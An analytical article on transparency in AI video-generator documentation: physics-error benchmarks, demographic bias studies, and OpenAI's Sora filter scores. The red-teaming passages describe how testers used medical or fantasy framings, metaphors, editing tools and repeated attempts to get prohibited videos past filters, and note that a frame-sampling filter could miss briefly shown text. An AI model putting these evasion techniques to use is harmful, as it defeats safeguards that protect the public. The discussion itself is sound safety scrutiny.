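In the Veo 3 card, Google's only sentence on limitations says that keeping complex scenes or complex motion fully consistent "remains a challenge". A year later, in the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind used the same phrase about consistency in edits, complex motion and accurate text, and postponed its test results. Neither card gives an error rate, so both statements would be true whether 5% or 95% of clips with complex motion went wrong.

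Google was more candid in the longer Veo report, in a passage on whether Veo 3 could help people cause harm. It calls the model "still poor at generating text" and prone to small hallucinations that mark videos as "clearly fake". It also mentions a bias towards cinematic footage with frequent cuts, which makes realistic coercive videos harder to produce. These defects are reassuring in a safety evaluation, but the customer-facing card omits them and describes the model's physics as convincing. A filmmaker would therefore have learned more about Veo 3's weaknesses from the safety evaluation than from the card's list of limitations.

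OpenAI admits in its launch post that Sora 2 "makes plenty of mistakes", which is as vague as Google's wording. But the post also contains a claim specific enough to test. OpenAI writes that earlier models were "overoptimistic" and might teleport the ball to the hoop when a basketball player missed a shot, whereas in Sora 2 the ball rebounds off the backboard. While the product was open, any user could have checked this by requesting a hundred missed shots and counting the rebounds.

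Runway provides the most useful list of limitations, naming three faults in Gen-4.5 with an example of each. Effects sometimes come before causes, as when a door opens before anyone presses the handle. Objects can vanish, such as a cup that disappears after something passes in front of it. Actions also succeed too often, so that a badly aimed kick still scores a goal. Runway says these faults are common to video generation models, although two months earlier OpenAI had presented the third as a weakness of older systems. Runway doesn't say how often the faults occur, but customers can use the list to know what to look for.

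### Independent tests of physics

Several groups have measured how often such faults occur. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) covers 12,718 generated videos. The researchers gave five models the first frame and a caption of real videos that show a clear physical process, then had 90 people with science or engineering degrees look for errors. Two of them checked each video separately, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

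The experts found at least one physical error in 79.2% of Sora 2's third-person clips and 79.4% of those from Veo 3.1 Fast, a cheaper version of Veo 3.1. Kling 2.5 had the lowest rate, 73.8%. In first-person clips, based on footage of people working in kitchens, the rates were 96.6% for Sora 2 and 97.5% for Veo 3.1 Fast. Common faults included scenes that changed inconsistently over time, objects that vanished and materials that behaved wrongly, such as a piece of ice that grew while it melted. These rates apply only to scenes with visible physics, and a model has fewer chances to make such errors in a clip of someone talking to the camera.

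In November 2026, Chen, Kang and colleagues published a stricter design in *PhyRubric*. They wrote 245 captions of everyday events, such as someone turning the switch on a desk lamp and the lamp coming on. Before anyone saw a video, they listed what it had to show and which visible signs would count as physical errors. Each of ten models made only one video per caption, so nobody could pick the best attempt. Safety filters blocked 17 of the videos. An AI system checked each remaining video against the list, and people then verified every verdict.

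A video passed if it showed the event with at most minor faults and contained at most minor physical errors. Seedance 2.5's videos passed 44.2% of the time and Veo 3.1's 36.2%. Among open models with a reported average, HunyuanVideo 1.5 averaged about 15% and no other reached 10%. With 245 captions, the margin of error on the two best scores is six or seven percentage points either way, so Seedance's lead could be partly due to chance.

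Chen and colleagues also found that models often avoid physical errors by not showing the event at all. If nobody turns the switch and the lamp glows throughout, the clip shows nothing physically impossible, so a test that scored only physics would reward it. This is a good reason to count a video only if it also follows the caption. It is also a reason to be cautious about showcases, since a nearly still scene can look flawless.

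Both groups deliberately used simple scenes. Each of the 245 captions describes a single event that takes about five seconds, and the source videos in *Physion-Eval* mostly show one physical interaction. Google's cards warn about complex scenes, complex motion and edits, but Veo 3.1 failed nearly two-thirds of the time on events as simple as switching on a lamp. A customer who relied on the wording of the Veo 3 card would expect trouble in the wrong place. (The card is for Veo 3, but it is unlikely that the older model was better at this.)

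Two other tests compare Sora 2 with Veo 3. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores each video on separate questions about objects, actions and physics. Sora 2 scored 0.95 on objects, 0.75 on actions and 0.69 on physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both models nearly always show the right objects but often get the actions or physics wrong. *MMGR* (2025) tests physical common sense with a small set of about 50 prompts. Sora 2 passed overall in 70% of cases and Veo 3 in 51%.

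| Test | What the score measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| *MMGR*, December 2025 | Share of videos that pass overall | Sora 2: 70%; Veo 3: 51% |
| Zhang and colleagues, March 2026 | Share of third-person videos with no physical error | Kling 2.5: 26%; Sora 2: 21%; Veo 3.1 Fast: 21% |
| *Physics Question Scene Graph*, June 2026 | Average score on physics questions | Sora 2: 0.69; Veo 3: 0.68 |
| Chen and colleagues, November 2026 | Share of videos that follow the caption with at most minor physical errors | Seedance 2.5: 44%; Veo 3.1: 36%; HunyuanVideo 1.5: about 15% |

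The results for Google's models range from 21% to 68%, mainly because the tests define success differently. Scores are much lower when experts fail a clip for any error than when a list of questions gives partial credit. The results also differ on whether Sora 2 is better than Google's models. In *MMGR*, Sora 2 leads by 19 points, but with 50 prompts the margin of error on that gap is also about 19 points. In the two larger tests, the models are almost level.

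These definitions also make it hard to measure progress. Hu and colleagues list success rates on an earlier test, VideoPhy-2, of 23.3% for the first Sora and 17.2% for HunyuanVideo. Chen and colleagues took their definition of success from VideoPhy-2, and the best score on their test is 44.2%. But they used different captions and a different scoring method, so the increase doesn't measure how much models have improved.

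Scores also depend on who or what judges the videos. Zhang and colleagues showed 16 untrained viewers a mixture of real clips and generated clips with clear errors. The viewers called the real clips realistic more often than the generated ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips and 48 to 62 for first-person clips. For the best AI judges, the gaps were only 19 and 10 points, respectively. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed errors in about 74% of the flawed third-person clips and 90% of the flawed first-person clips. Physics scores from an AI judge with no human check are therefore probably too generous, and newer judges need testing before anyone relies on them.

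If ordinary viewers accept many third-person clips with clear physical errors as realistic, arena voters probably will too, so a high Elo score is weak evidence for a claim like Runway's "unprecedented physical accuracy".

Another approach depends less on judges. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2026, introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 396 real eight-second videos of 66 physical scenarios. These cover collisions, fluids, magnetism and other subjects, and researchers can compare a model's version of each event with what happened. Zhang and colleagues object that Physics-IQ's measurements follow individual objects and so don't extend to things like fluids and fire.

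### Demographic bias

When a prompt asks only for a doctor, the model has to fill in the person's race, gender and age. Google tested this with 2,240 Veo 3 videos, 16 for each of 140 professions. It looked at age and gender together because earlier models had tended to make women younger. It also checked whether the model followed prompts that specified such traits.

Google published only one result from this test, the skew towards lighter skin. The report gives no results for gender, age, the two combined, or prompts that specified a trait. Google must have had figures, since its staff sorted every video into categories. With 2,240 videos, it could have stated the overall share of women to within about two percentage points.

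Independent studies have published numbers, usually from smaller samples. WIRED gave the first Sora 25 prompts ten times each, according to Futurism. WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reported that pilots, chief executives and professors in the videos were men and flight attendants were women. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), a study of 120 Sora videos, found that a prompt for a muscular person produced only men, while "attractive" produced mostly women and "ugly" produced an even split.

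Ten clips per prompt are enough to detect a strong skew but not to measure it. If a quarter of the pilots Sora generates were women, all ten clips would show men about 6% of the time. With Google's 16 clips per profession, that would fall to 1%.

In October 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing tested four newer models, Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and MiniMax's Hailuo, for its *AI Diversity Report*. Staff asked for videos that each showed up to 25 people of one profession, then counted the people by perceived gender and race. Across the four models, 89% of chief executives were men. People who appeared white made up 77% of those in high-paid jobs and 54% of those in low-paid ones.

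These results show why a single sentence about skin tone isn't enough. When Kapwing prompted Veo 3 for cashiers, fast-food workers and social workers, none of the people it generated were white. A model can skew towards lighter skin on average and still show people with darker skin in the worst-paid jobs, and Google's summary would be accurate whether or not it did this. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards so that an average wouldn't conceal such differences.

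Kapwing's numbers call for some caution. The company sells access to several of these models, although that gives it little reason to exaggerate their faults. A bigger problem is that the 25 people in one clip are not independent results, because a model that makes one chief executive a man may make the others men too. Google's method of generating separate clips is better, so its missing figures would have been more useful.

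*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) measures associations without counting people. The researchers generated 3,660 Sora videos, mostly of faces on a grey background, and measured how similar the videos were to each other using CLIP, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. If videos of engineers resemble videos of men more than videos of women, the method records an association between engineers and men. The researchers report the strength of each association as an effect size, and count anything above 0.8 as large.

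Videos of white Americans were more strongly associated with pleasant things than videos of Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.13. The effect size for flowers compared with insects was 1.54. Across 17 occupations, the association with men correlated with the real percentage of men in the job (0.93), and the association with white people correlated with the real percentage of white people (0.83). These correlations don't show whether Sora reproduced or exaggerated the workforce's imbalances. CLIP may also add bias from the pictures it was trained on, although people who checked the results for occupations and awards agreed with the direction of the significant ones.

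Sun and colleagues then tested adding an instruction against bias to each prompt. The instruction shifted nearly all the results towards women and Black people. This reduced the bias for jobs that Sora had associated with white men, but increased it for janitors and postal workers, whom Sora already associated with Black people. A developer that reports lower average bias could therefore have made it worse for some jobs.

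Whether a generator counts as biased also depends on the target. Some people want its output to match the real workforce, and others want it to show a wider range of people than that. Kapwing compared its counts with American employment figures and found women under-represented by about 9 percentage points in high-paid jobs and 7 in low-paid ones, so the four models together missed even the first, less demanding target. Google says it aims for "a variety of outputs", which is closer to the second target, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close Veo 3 came.

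Sorting people by skin tone, age and gender, as Google did, misses some forms of bias. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) includes a case study of 24 videos from Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1. In one, a truck driver fails at a task and Veo 3.1 adds canned laughter.

The causes are harder to establish than the patterns. *VABench* (2025) reports that people in Veo 3's videos look mostly Caucasian and those in Seedance's mostly Asian, and suggests that each model reflects the region where its developer collected data. The observation is an impression from looking through samples, without counts. The explanation is plausible, but captions that seldom mention appearance could also cause a skew, as the experiments with coloured letters suggest.

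### Abilities missing from the launch card

The documents can also leave out things a model does well. In May 2025, Google's launch card presented Veo 3 as a tool for making videos. Four months later, Wiedemer and colleagues reported that Veo 3 could also find the edges of objects in a photograph, separate them from their background, complete symmetrical patterns and solve mazes, although nobody had trained it for these tasks. They supplied a picture as the first frame, described the task in words and examined the resulting video. For a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green one, and a program checked whether the red circle had crossed a wall.

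"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" covers 18,384 generated videos, with 62 tasks judged by eye and seven measured quantitatively. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Scores that allow ten attempts measure ability rather than reliability. If all the mazes were equally hard, Veo 3 would need to succeed in only 14% of single attempts to reach its score, and Veo 2 in about 1.5%. The real rates are higher if some mazes were harder than others.

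Veo 3's best edge-detection score in ten attempts was 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. Wiedemer and colleagues note that some of Veo 3's outlines were more detailed than the official answers, which lowered its score.

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" also considers whether another model produced some of Veo 3's results. The service used in the tests passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and the researchers acknowledge that this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes and several other tasks, they confirmed that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the answer from the picture alone. The Veo 3 card doesn't mention a rewriter, so readers can't tell from it which abilities belong to the video model and which to the service around it.

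Readers of the launch card had no way to predict these abilities, but the omission isn't evidence that Google concealed anything. Google may not have known about the abilities in May, and the researchers found them using the version of Veo 3 that Google sells to the public, so any customer could have made the same discoveries.

Abilities like these are easy to overlook because they depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On the symmetry task, the best prompt's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than the worst's for simple shapes and 64 points higher for random patterns. Veo 3 also separated objects better when Wiedemer and colleagues asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because its training videos contained many green screens. So a developer can't conclude from one failed prompt that the model is unable to do a task.

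## What do OpenAI's published safety scores measure?

A prompt for a prohibited video that fails once may work on the next attempt, so a developer has to test its filters on many examples and report how often they fail. OpenAI did this in both of its Sora system cards. The first card, from December 2024, has results for three kinds of filter, and the Sora 2 card, from September 2025, has a table of twelve percentages. OpenAI gives these percentages to two decimal places, but readers need several other facts to work out how many harmful videos could have reached users.

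### The layers of filtering

In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI describes two main layers of filtering, one for inputs and one for outputs. The input filters also checked uploaded pictures, and the output filters included classifiers for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI applied both layers more strictly to users who might be under 18.

For the first Sora, OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words and used a language model to rewrite prompts, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. Software from the child-protection charity Thorn compared uploads with known abuse images. Because a video takes a few seconds to generate, OpenAI could also run slower, more precise checks without making users wait longer.

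A harmful video reaches a user only if every safety layer misses it, so one layer's error rate isn't the error rate of the whole product.

### How OpenAI tested Sora 2

OpenAI started with thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming, which were designed to produce prohibited videos. It sorted them by policy area and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, which lacks the usual training to refuse. It then graded the resulting videos and turned the collection into an automated test of the production filters.

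The helpful-only version is useful because a model that avoids making violating videos gives testers few videos to try the filters on. OpenAI had this problem with a later image generator. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that one mode produced so few violating images that the company had to rerun the same prompts to collect enough.

OpenAI reports two scores for each category. `not_unsafe` is recall, the share of violating videos that the filters blocked. `not_overrefuse` is the share of harmless videos that the filters allowed. The last two columns below use these scores to show how often the filters allowed violating videos and blocked harmless ones.

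| Category | `not_unsafe` | `not_overrefuse` | Violating videos missed per 1,000 | Harmless videos blocked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without use of likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 | 38 |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with use of likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 | 30 |
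| Violative political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 | 9 |

The filters missed fewer harmful videos in the self-harm category than in any other, but they also blocked the most harmless ones there. For violence, they missed 16 times as many harmful videos and blocked fewer harmless ones. A classifier usually gives each video a score, and the developer sets the threshold for blocking. OpenAI may have set a low threshold for self-harm because it considered missing a harmful video much worse than blocking a film scene about depression.

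The card doesn't give the source of the harmless videos. They were probably chosen because they resembled banned content, such as a battle scene without gore. If they had been ordinary clips, the self-harm filter alone would have blocked about one in 20 of the videos that customers made, which customers are unlikely to have tolerated. Over-refusal in normal use was therefore probably much lower than in the table, but the table doesn't show how much lower.

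The scores also depend on the grader. If it mistakenly labels a violating video as harmless, a filter that blocked the video is marked wrong. OpenAI doesn't describe the grader for Sora 2. For Images 2.0, it used a reasoning model and took the consensus of ten judgements per image. This reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with a type of image that the grader always gets wrong.

OpenAI's `not_unsafe` scores for Sora 2 can't be compared with those for its earlier GPT-4o image generator, although both have the same label. For GPT-4o, the metric measured whether the system produced a violating image at all (OpenAI, 2025). A system could pass that test without any filter blocking anything, simply because the model drew something harmless.

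### From a score to the number of harmful videos

A recall of 95.10% for violence means that the output filters let through 49 of every 1,000 violating videos of the kind OpenAI tested. To estimate how many violent videos reached users, an outsider would need several more figures:

$$H = R \times a \times p \times g \times (1 - r)$$

$H$ is the number of violating videos that reach users, $R$ is the number of requests, and $a$ is the share of requests that seek prohibited violence. A share $p$ of those violent requests get past the input filters, and the model produces a violating video for a share $g$ of the ones that get past. The recall of the output filters is $r$.

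Suppose users make a million requests and 1% seek prohibited violence. If a fifth of those pass the input filters and the model complies half the time, the output filters receive 1,000 violating videos and miss 49. If instead 5% of requests seek violence and half of those pass the input filters, the output filters miss about 610. The published score is the same in both cases. Only $r$ comes from OpenAI. The other figures are assumed because the Sora 2 card doesn't give them.

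The formula also assumes that the output filters work equally well on videos whose prompts the input filters missed. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 suggest that output filters work somewhat worse in such cases. The image filter caught 598 of 685 violating images (87%), but only 129 of the 156 whose prompts the prompt filter had missed (83%). The two filters tend to miss the same cases. If the same was true of Sora 2, its output filters would have missed more than 49 in 1,000 of the violent videos that reached them in practice.

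The Images 2.0 card also shows that comparing products by recall can be misleading. OpenAI tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated from adversarial prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
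| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed per 1,000 images generated | 8.7 | 8.4 |

An adversarial prompt was about equally likely to end in a visible violating image with or without thinking mode. Recall suggests the filters were about three times as likely to miss a violating image in thinking mode, but the thinking model made far fewer of them. Readers can't calculate the same likelihood for Sora 2, because OpenAI tested a helpful-only version and doesn't report how often the version it sold to customers produced violating videos.

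OpenAI warns in the Images 2.0 card that its results are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". The Sora 2 card has no such warning beside its table, although the test prompts were also adversarial.

Repeated attempts also raise an abuser's chance of success. If an abuser gets 20 violent videos as far as the output filters, and each has a 4.9% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 63% ($1 - 0.951^{20}$). The real chance could be lower, since the filters will often block close variations of one video together and OpenAI penalised users who broke its rules. It could also be higher, because abusers learn from their failures. In the first Sora card, OpenAI says testers took the most worrying clip they had managed to make and used it as the starting point for content that no single prompt would produce.

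### How many videos are behind each percentage?

In the first card, OpenAI reports that its filters stopped 97.25% of violating nudity samples at the input stage and 97.59% by the end of the process. It puts the number of samples at about 200. The 95% margin of error for the second score is therefore:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9759 \times 0.0241}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

The margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a filter that misses 1% of violating samples could get the same score as one that misses 4%.

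The figures also can't both come from exactly 200 samples, since each sample would be worth half a point and the score would have to be 97.5% or 98%. The smallest number that fits both is 291. With 291 samples, eight got past the input filters and seven got past everything, so the output filters stopped only one of the eight. The ratio stays about the same for any larger sample, because it depends only on the two percentages. The output filters may still have been useful, since some of the prompts that passed may have led to harmless videos, which the filters were right to allow. OpenAI doesn't report how many did.

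For Sora 2, OpenAI mentions "thousands" of prompts but not how many videos were in each category. The score of 95.52% for political persuasion could mean that the filters caught 64 of 67 videos (a margin of error of about five points) or 6,400 of 6,700 (about half a point). Readers can't work out the sample size from the two decimal places, because seven of the twelve scores end in zero, when chance would produce about one. OpenAI may have rounded some scores to one decimal place or used round sample sizes such as 1,000.

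If each category had about 500 violating videos, the gap between violence (95.10%) and extremism (96.82%) could easily be due to chance, but the lead for self-harm would be too large for chance to explain. Readers would need the actual counts to know whether violence was really the weakest category.

Readers can sometimes work out counts that a system card omits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives only percentages, but it gives them for three models tested on the same prompts. For sexual content, 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% of prompts ended in a visible violating image, which matches one, two and four out of 193. For extremism, the figures match a set of 39 prompts. OpenAI reports no visible violating images from either new model in that category, but with 39 prompts the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

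The Images 2.5 card discloses more about the uncertainty in its scores than the Sora 2 card does. OpenAI notes that sample sizes vary between policies and that its automated labels may contain errors, and it marks which differences from Images 2.0 are statistically significant. The share of prompts ending in a visible violating image fell from 1.64% to 1.09% for the larger new model, but this difference was not significant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

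### An error in the first card

The first card's most detailed results are for a classifier that decides whether a picture shows a person under 18. OpenAI used it to reject requests to animate photographs of children, but it allowed drawings and cartoons of children if they weren't sexual. The right answer for a drawing of a child is therefore "not a child". OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 pictures:

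| Pictures | Number | Classified as a child | Classified as not a child | Printed accuracy | Accuracy from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 958 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI swapped the accuracies for realistic and fictitious adults in its table. With the rows corrected, the figures match the published counts to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The classifier mistook 26 of every 1,000 realistic adults for children, but the printed figure implies 7. Readers can find this mistake by recalculating the accuracies from the counts, but people outside the company couldn't detect a similar one in the Sora 2 table because it doesn't include counts.

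The error matters because most uploaded photographs of people probably show adults. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 show a child. The classifier would flag about 49 of the children and 25 of the adults, so a third of the flagged photographs would show adults. With the printed accuracy, the share would be only an eighth.

The counts also show that OpenAI understates the classifier's errors. It writes that the classifiers "may occasionally flag adult or non-realistic images of children by mistake", but the classifier wrongly flagged 31% of the drawings of children. These 323 drawings account for most of its 366 false alarms.

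OpenAI summarises the test with a recall of 97.86% and a precision of 80.95%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and it depends on the mix of items in the test. OpenAI also reports a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80% for its filter against deceptive election content, tested on about 500 synthetic prompts. If half of those prompts were violations, the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 7% if only 1 in 100 prompts in real use were violations. It would fall less if the harmless test prompts were unusually hard to judge, but the card doesn't describe them. The Sora 2 card's over-refusal score is easier to use because it doesn't change with the share of violations.

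The under-18 table doesn't break results down by racial group, although OpenAI acknowledges that age classifiers may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. OpenAI (2026) has since published such a breakdown for another product, in a model card released on 16 November 2026 for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. A single average would have hidden this gap. The result doesn't apply to the Sora filters, which used other classifiers, but it is a good reason to ask for the same breakdown.

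OpenAI has also published scores for a model closely related to one of Sora's filters. OpenAI wrote in the first card that Sora used the classifier behind its Moderation API, a free service for screening content. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the API model's results on written text, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each score averages precision over all possible thresholds, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The document has no scores for images or video, so readers can learn little from it about how well the classifier worked in Sora. It also lists sexual content involving minors as a category for text only, whereas OpenAI wrote in the Sora card that its classifier checked text, images and video for such content. Sora may have used a different version of the model.

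### Comparing the two cards

The second card isn't simply a shorter version of the first. Each contains results that the other lacks.

| | Sora (December 2024) | Sora 2 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 20 named people and the company Scale AI, in nine countries | Unnamed members of OpenAI's Red Team Network |
| Amount of red teaming | More than 15,000 generations | Not mentioned |
| Methods that got past the filters | Several described | Not mentioned |
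| Sample sizes | Given for all three tests | "Thousands" of prompts in total |
| Input filters | Scored for nudity | No score |
| Violence and self-harm | Tested, but no scores | Recall and over-refusal |
| Politics | Recall and precision for deceptive election content | Recall and over-refusal for political persuasion |
| Child safety | Counts for the under-18 classifier | No score |
| Impersonation, fraud and copyrighted characters | No scores | No scores |

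The first card's account of red teaming is more useful because it includes findings. Testers found that prompts with a medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections. They also used metaphors and suggestive wording to get prohibited videos. With Sora's editing tools, they could turn harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive videos.

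In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI lists the subjects that red teamers covered and says their insights led to changes in prompt filters, blocked words and thresholds, but it doesn't say what they found. The card refers to "internal red teamers" in the overview and "external testers" later. Both groups may have taken part, but readers can't tell how much of the testing was external.

The nudity score fell from 97.59% for the first Sora to 96.04% for Sora 2 videos without a real person's likeness, but this doesn't show that the filters got worse. The first score covers the input and output filters together, while the second covers only the output stage. The prompts were also different, and with about 200 samples, chance alone could explain a gap of that size.

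Some of the missing rows are harder to justify than others. OpenAI couldn't lawfully have had a helpful-only model generate sexual videos of children to test its filters. But it could have tested the Sora 2 filters on ordinary pictures of children and adults, as it did for the first Sora.

OpenAI had classifiers against "certain fraudulent purposes" but didn't report how well they worked. Fraud and impersonation depend heavily on context, and OpenAI writes that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content, but it could have reported results for the cases its classifiers were built for. The omission matters because NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* reports that the released product made videos of false claims in 80% of tests.

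The Sora 2 card doesn't mention copyright. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), posted the same day, says the company blocks attempts to imitate living musicians or existing music, but neither document contains a score for this.

Red teamers also tested Sora 2 for "wrongdoing", which has no row in the table either. The Images 2.5 card suggests that such a row would be useful. In its category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the larger new model's filters blocked 10.2% of adversarial prompts and let 2.86% through as visible violating images. That implies a recall of roughly 78%, the lowest of the nine categories. The six categories in the Sora 2 table may have been easier than the ones OpenAI left out.

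The Sora 2 scores also describe the product only at launch, when users couldn't upload photorealistic pictures of people except through a feature that recorded a person's consent. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that those people had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos, but the online card still contains the same twelve scores as the original PDF. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 98.40% recall for sexual content with a real person's likeness still held after the change.

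### Would more detail help abusers?

Some details would help people get around a filter. A list of blocked words would show them which synonyms to try, and a prompt that worked in testing might also work on another company's generator. OpenAI disclosed that the first Sora's election filter checked one frame per second of finished video, so an abuser could infer that a false headline shown for half a second might fall between two checks. The Sora 2 card doesn't give the rate, which is a reasonable omission.

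*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) discusses this objection for classifiers that protect children. It compares the objection to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a computer system by hiding how it works. Security specialists broadly agree that relying on secrecy alone does more harm than good, because attackers find the weaknesses anyway. They recommend several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. Disclosure also lets a team that knows where its classifier is weak send those cases to human reviewers.

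This is a good argument against keeping everything secret, but it doesn't show that developers should publish everything. Secrecy can still be useful as one of several defenses. A weakness in a classifier may also take longer to fix than an ordinary software bug, because the developer may have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. The sensible compromise is to publish a weakness after fixing it, as OpenAI did with the medical and fantasy settings.

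Most of what the Sora 2 card lacks isn't sensitive in this way. An abuser who learns that OpenAI tested 500 violent videos instead of 5,000 still doesn't know what to type. The same is true of the source of the harmless videos, the grader's error rate and the recall of the input filters. OpenAI published counts, a description of the grader and separate results for each layer when it released Images 2.0, seven months after Sora 2. It evidently didn't think that these details would endanger a product that people were still using. (It did drop the over-refusal scores, so readers can't tell how many harmless images the filters block.)

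Whether to publish a score for a missing category is harder to decide, because a low recall for fraud might attract fraudsters. But someone willing to make 20 attempts can find a weak filter without reading a system card, while customers and regulators can't easily run such tests on a large scale. OpenAI also published a recall of 61% for one group of children while its classifier was in use, and that figure is far more sensitive than any in the Sora 2 table.

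OpenAI had less reason to keep its test prompts secret after it closed Sora in April 2026, since nobody can attack the filters of a product that no longer exists. But it built those filters partly from safeguards for its other products, so a prompt that fooled them might still work elsewhere. That risk is a reason to keep the prompts private, but it doesn't justify withholding how many there were.

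Companies also have reasons to withhold scores that have little to do with abusers. Rodriguez and colleagues point to fear of criticism and legal liability, and François and colleagues to reluctance to go first, because an imperfect score looks bad when competitors publish nothing. (Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card proposal, co-wrote both articles.) OpenAI took that risk by publishing scores for Sora 2. A reader could easily conclude from the table, without evidence, that its filters let more prohibited content through than those of a company that published no scores.

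François and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation keep a private set of test material and run each developer's classifier on it. The developer would receive results in a standard format, broken down by type of content and demographic group, but would never see the material. They designed the scheme for child abuse images, which are illegal to possess in most countries, but it would also suit violent or deceptive videos. It would make companies' scores comparable without requiring them to publish their prompts. The organisation would have to replace the test material as generators improved, and it would need access to filters that developers now run only on their own servers.

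## How are deepfakes and other severe misuse risks assessed?

OpenAI's filter scores for Sora 2 don't measure how much harm someone could do with the videos that got through. Google tried to assess this for Veo 3 in about 400 words of its Veo report.

### Google's assessment of Veo 3

Google looked for risks in self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity, which developers more often test in language models. It considered how a video generator's clips might contribute to these risks, since the generator can't copy itself to another computer or attack a network. For example, Google tested whether Veo 3 could produce tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, training footage for harmful robots, or viral videos that would bring in money.

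It found "little evidence of risks in these domains" and attributed this to three weaknesses that the customer-facing card omits: the model renders text poorly, its videos contain small errors that reveal they are fake, and its style is cinematic. Many kinds of misuse need text, and a realistic coercive video, such as a staged hostage scene, would look less polished.

Google also tested scenes involving weapons and concluded that Veo 3 wasn't accurate or consistent enough to meaningfully help anyone cause harm. These tests included fake footage of attacks, which could cause panic if people believed it. Technical accuracy matters much less for that risk, because most viewers don't know what a real attack looks like. In Zhang and colleagues' physics study, untrained viewers rated many clips as realistic despite clear errors.

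All of these results are described in words rather than numbers. Google doesn't disclose how many videos it generated, who judged them or what result would have counted as dangerous. "Little evidence" could therefore mean one worrying clip in 1,000 or one in 20. In separate tests that covered deepfakes and misinformation, Google found policy violations and fixed "specific issues" before launch, but it doesn't say which ones.

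Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines thresholds for dangerous abilities, called Critical Capability Levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes how it assesses models against them. In April 2026 Google added another set, called Tracked Capability Levels. The Veo 3 report doesn't apply any such level, so readers can't tell how close the model came to one.

It is also unclear whether anyone outside Google took part in the testing. In the Veo 3 card, Google says some of its tests served "independent review", but the people who ran them were independent only of the team that built the model. The card mentions external red teams, while the longer report mentions internal teams and "recruited participants". The report also says there were four forms of evaluation but lists three.

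### How good is a "quite good" deepfake?

Google's findings were reassuring except that Veo 3 could produce "quite good" deepfakes when given a starting image. Google adds that these were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools and much harder to control, especially the speech.

The comparison is useful because a model adds little risk if abusers already have something better, but that depends on the abuser. A skilled forger would choose the dedicated tool, while someone unwilling to install one might still upload a photograph to an app. A fake also doesn't have to match the best available to deceive a relative who watches it once on a phone. Google doesn't name the tools or explain how it compared them.

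A developer could replace "quite good" with a number by showing viewers real and generated clips of the same person and asking which are real. If viewers were right half the time, they would be no better than guessing. With 400 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

ByteDance ran a similar study for *Seedance 2.0*, in which evaluators tried to tell the model's clips from real ones, and used the results to improve how its videos look. The same experiment would be just as useful in a safety assessment if the developer published the share of fakes that viewers recognised.

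### Google's newer models

A model's weaknesses are only temporarily reassuring, since developers work to remove them. A year after the Veo 3 report, Google was advertising several abilities that Veo 3 had lacked. The right-hand column below comes from the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash and from Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini Omni.

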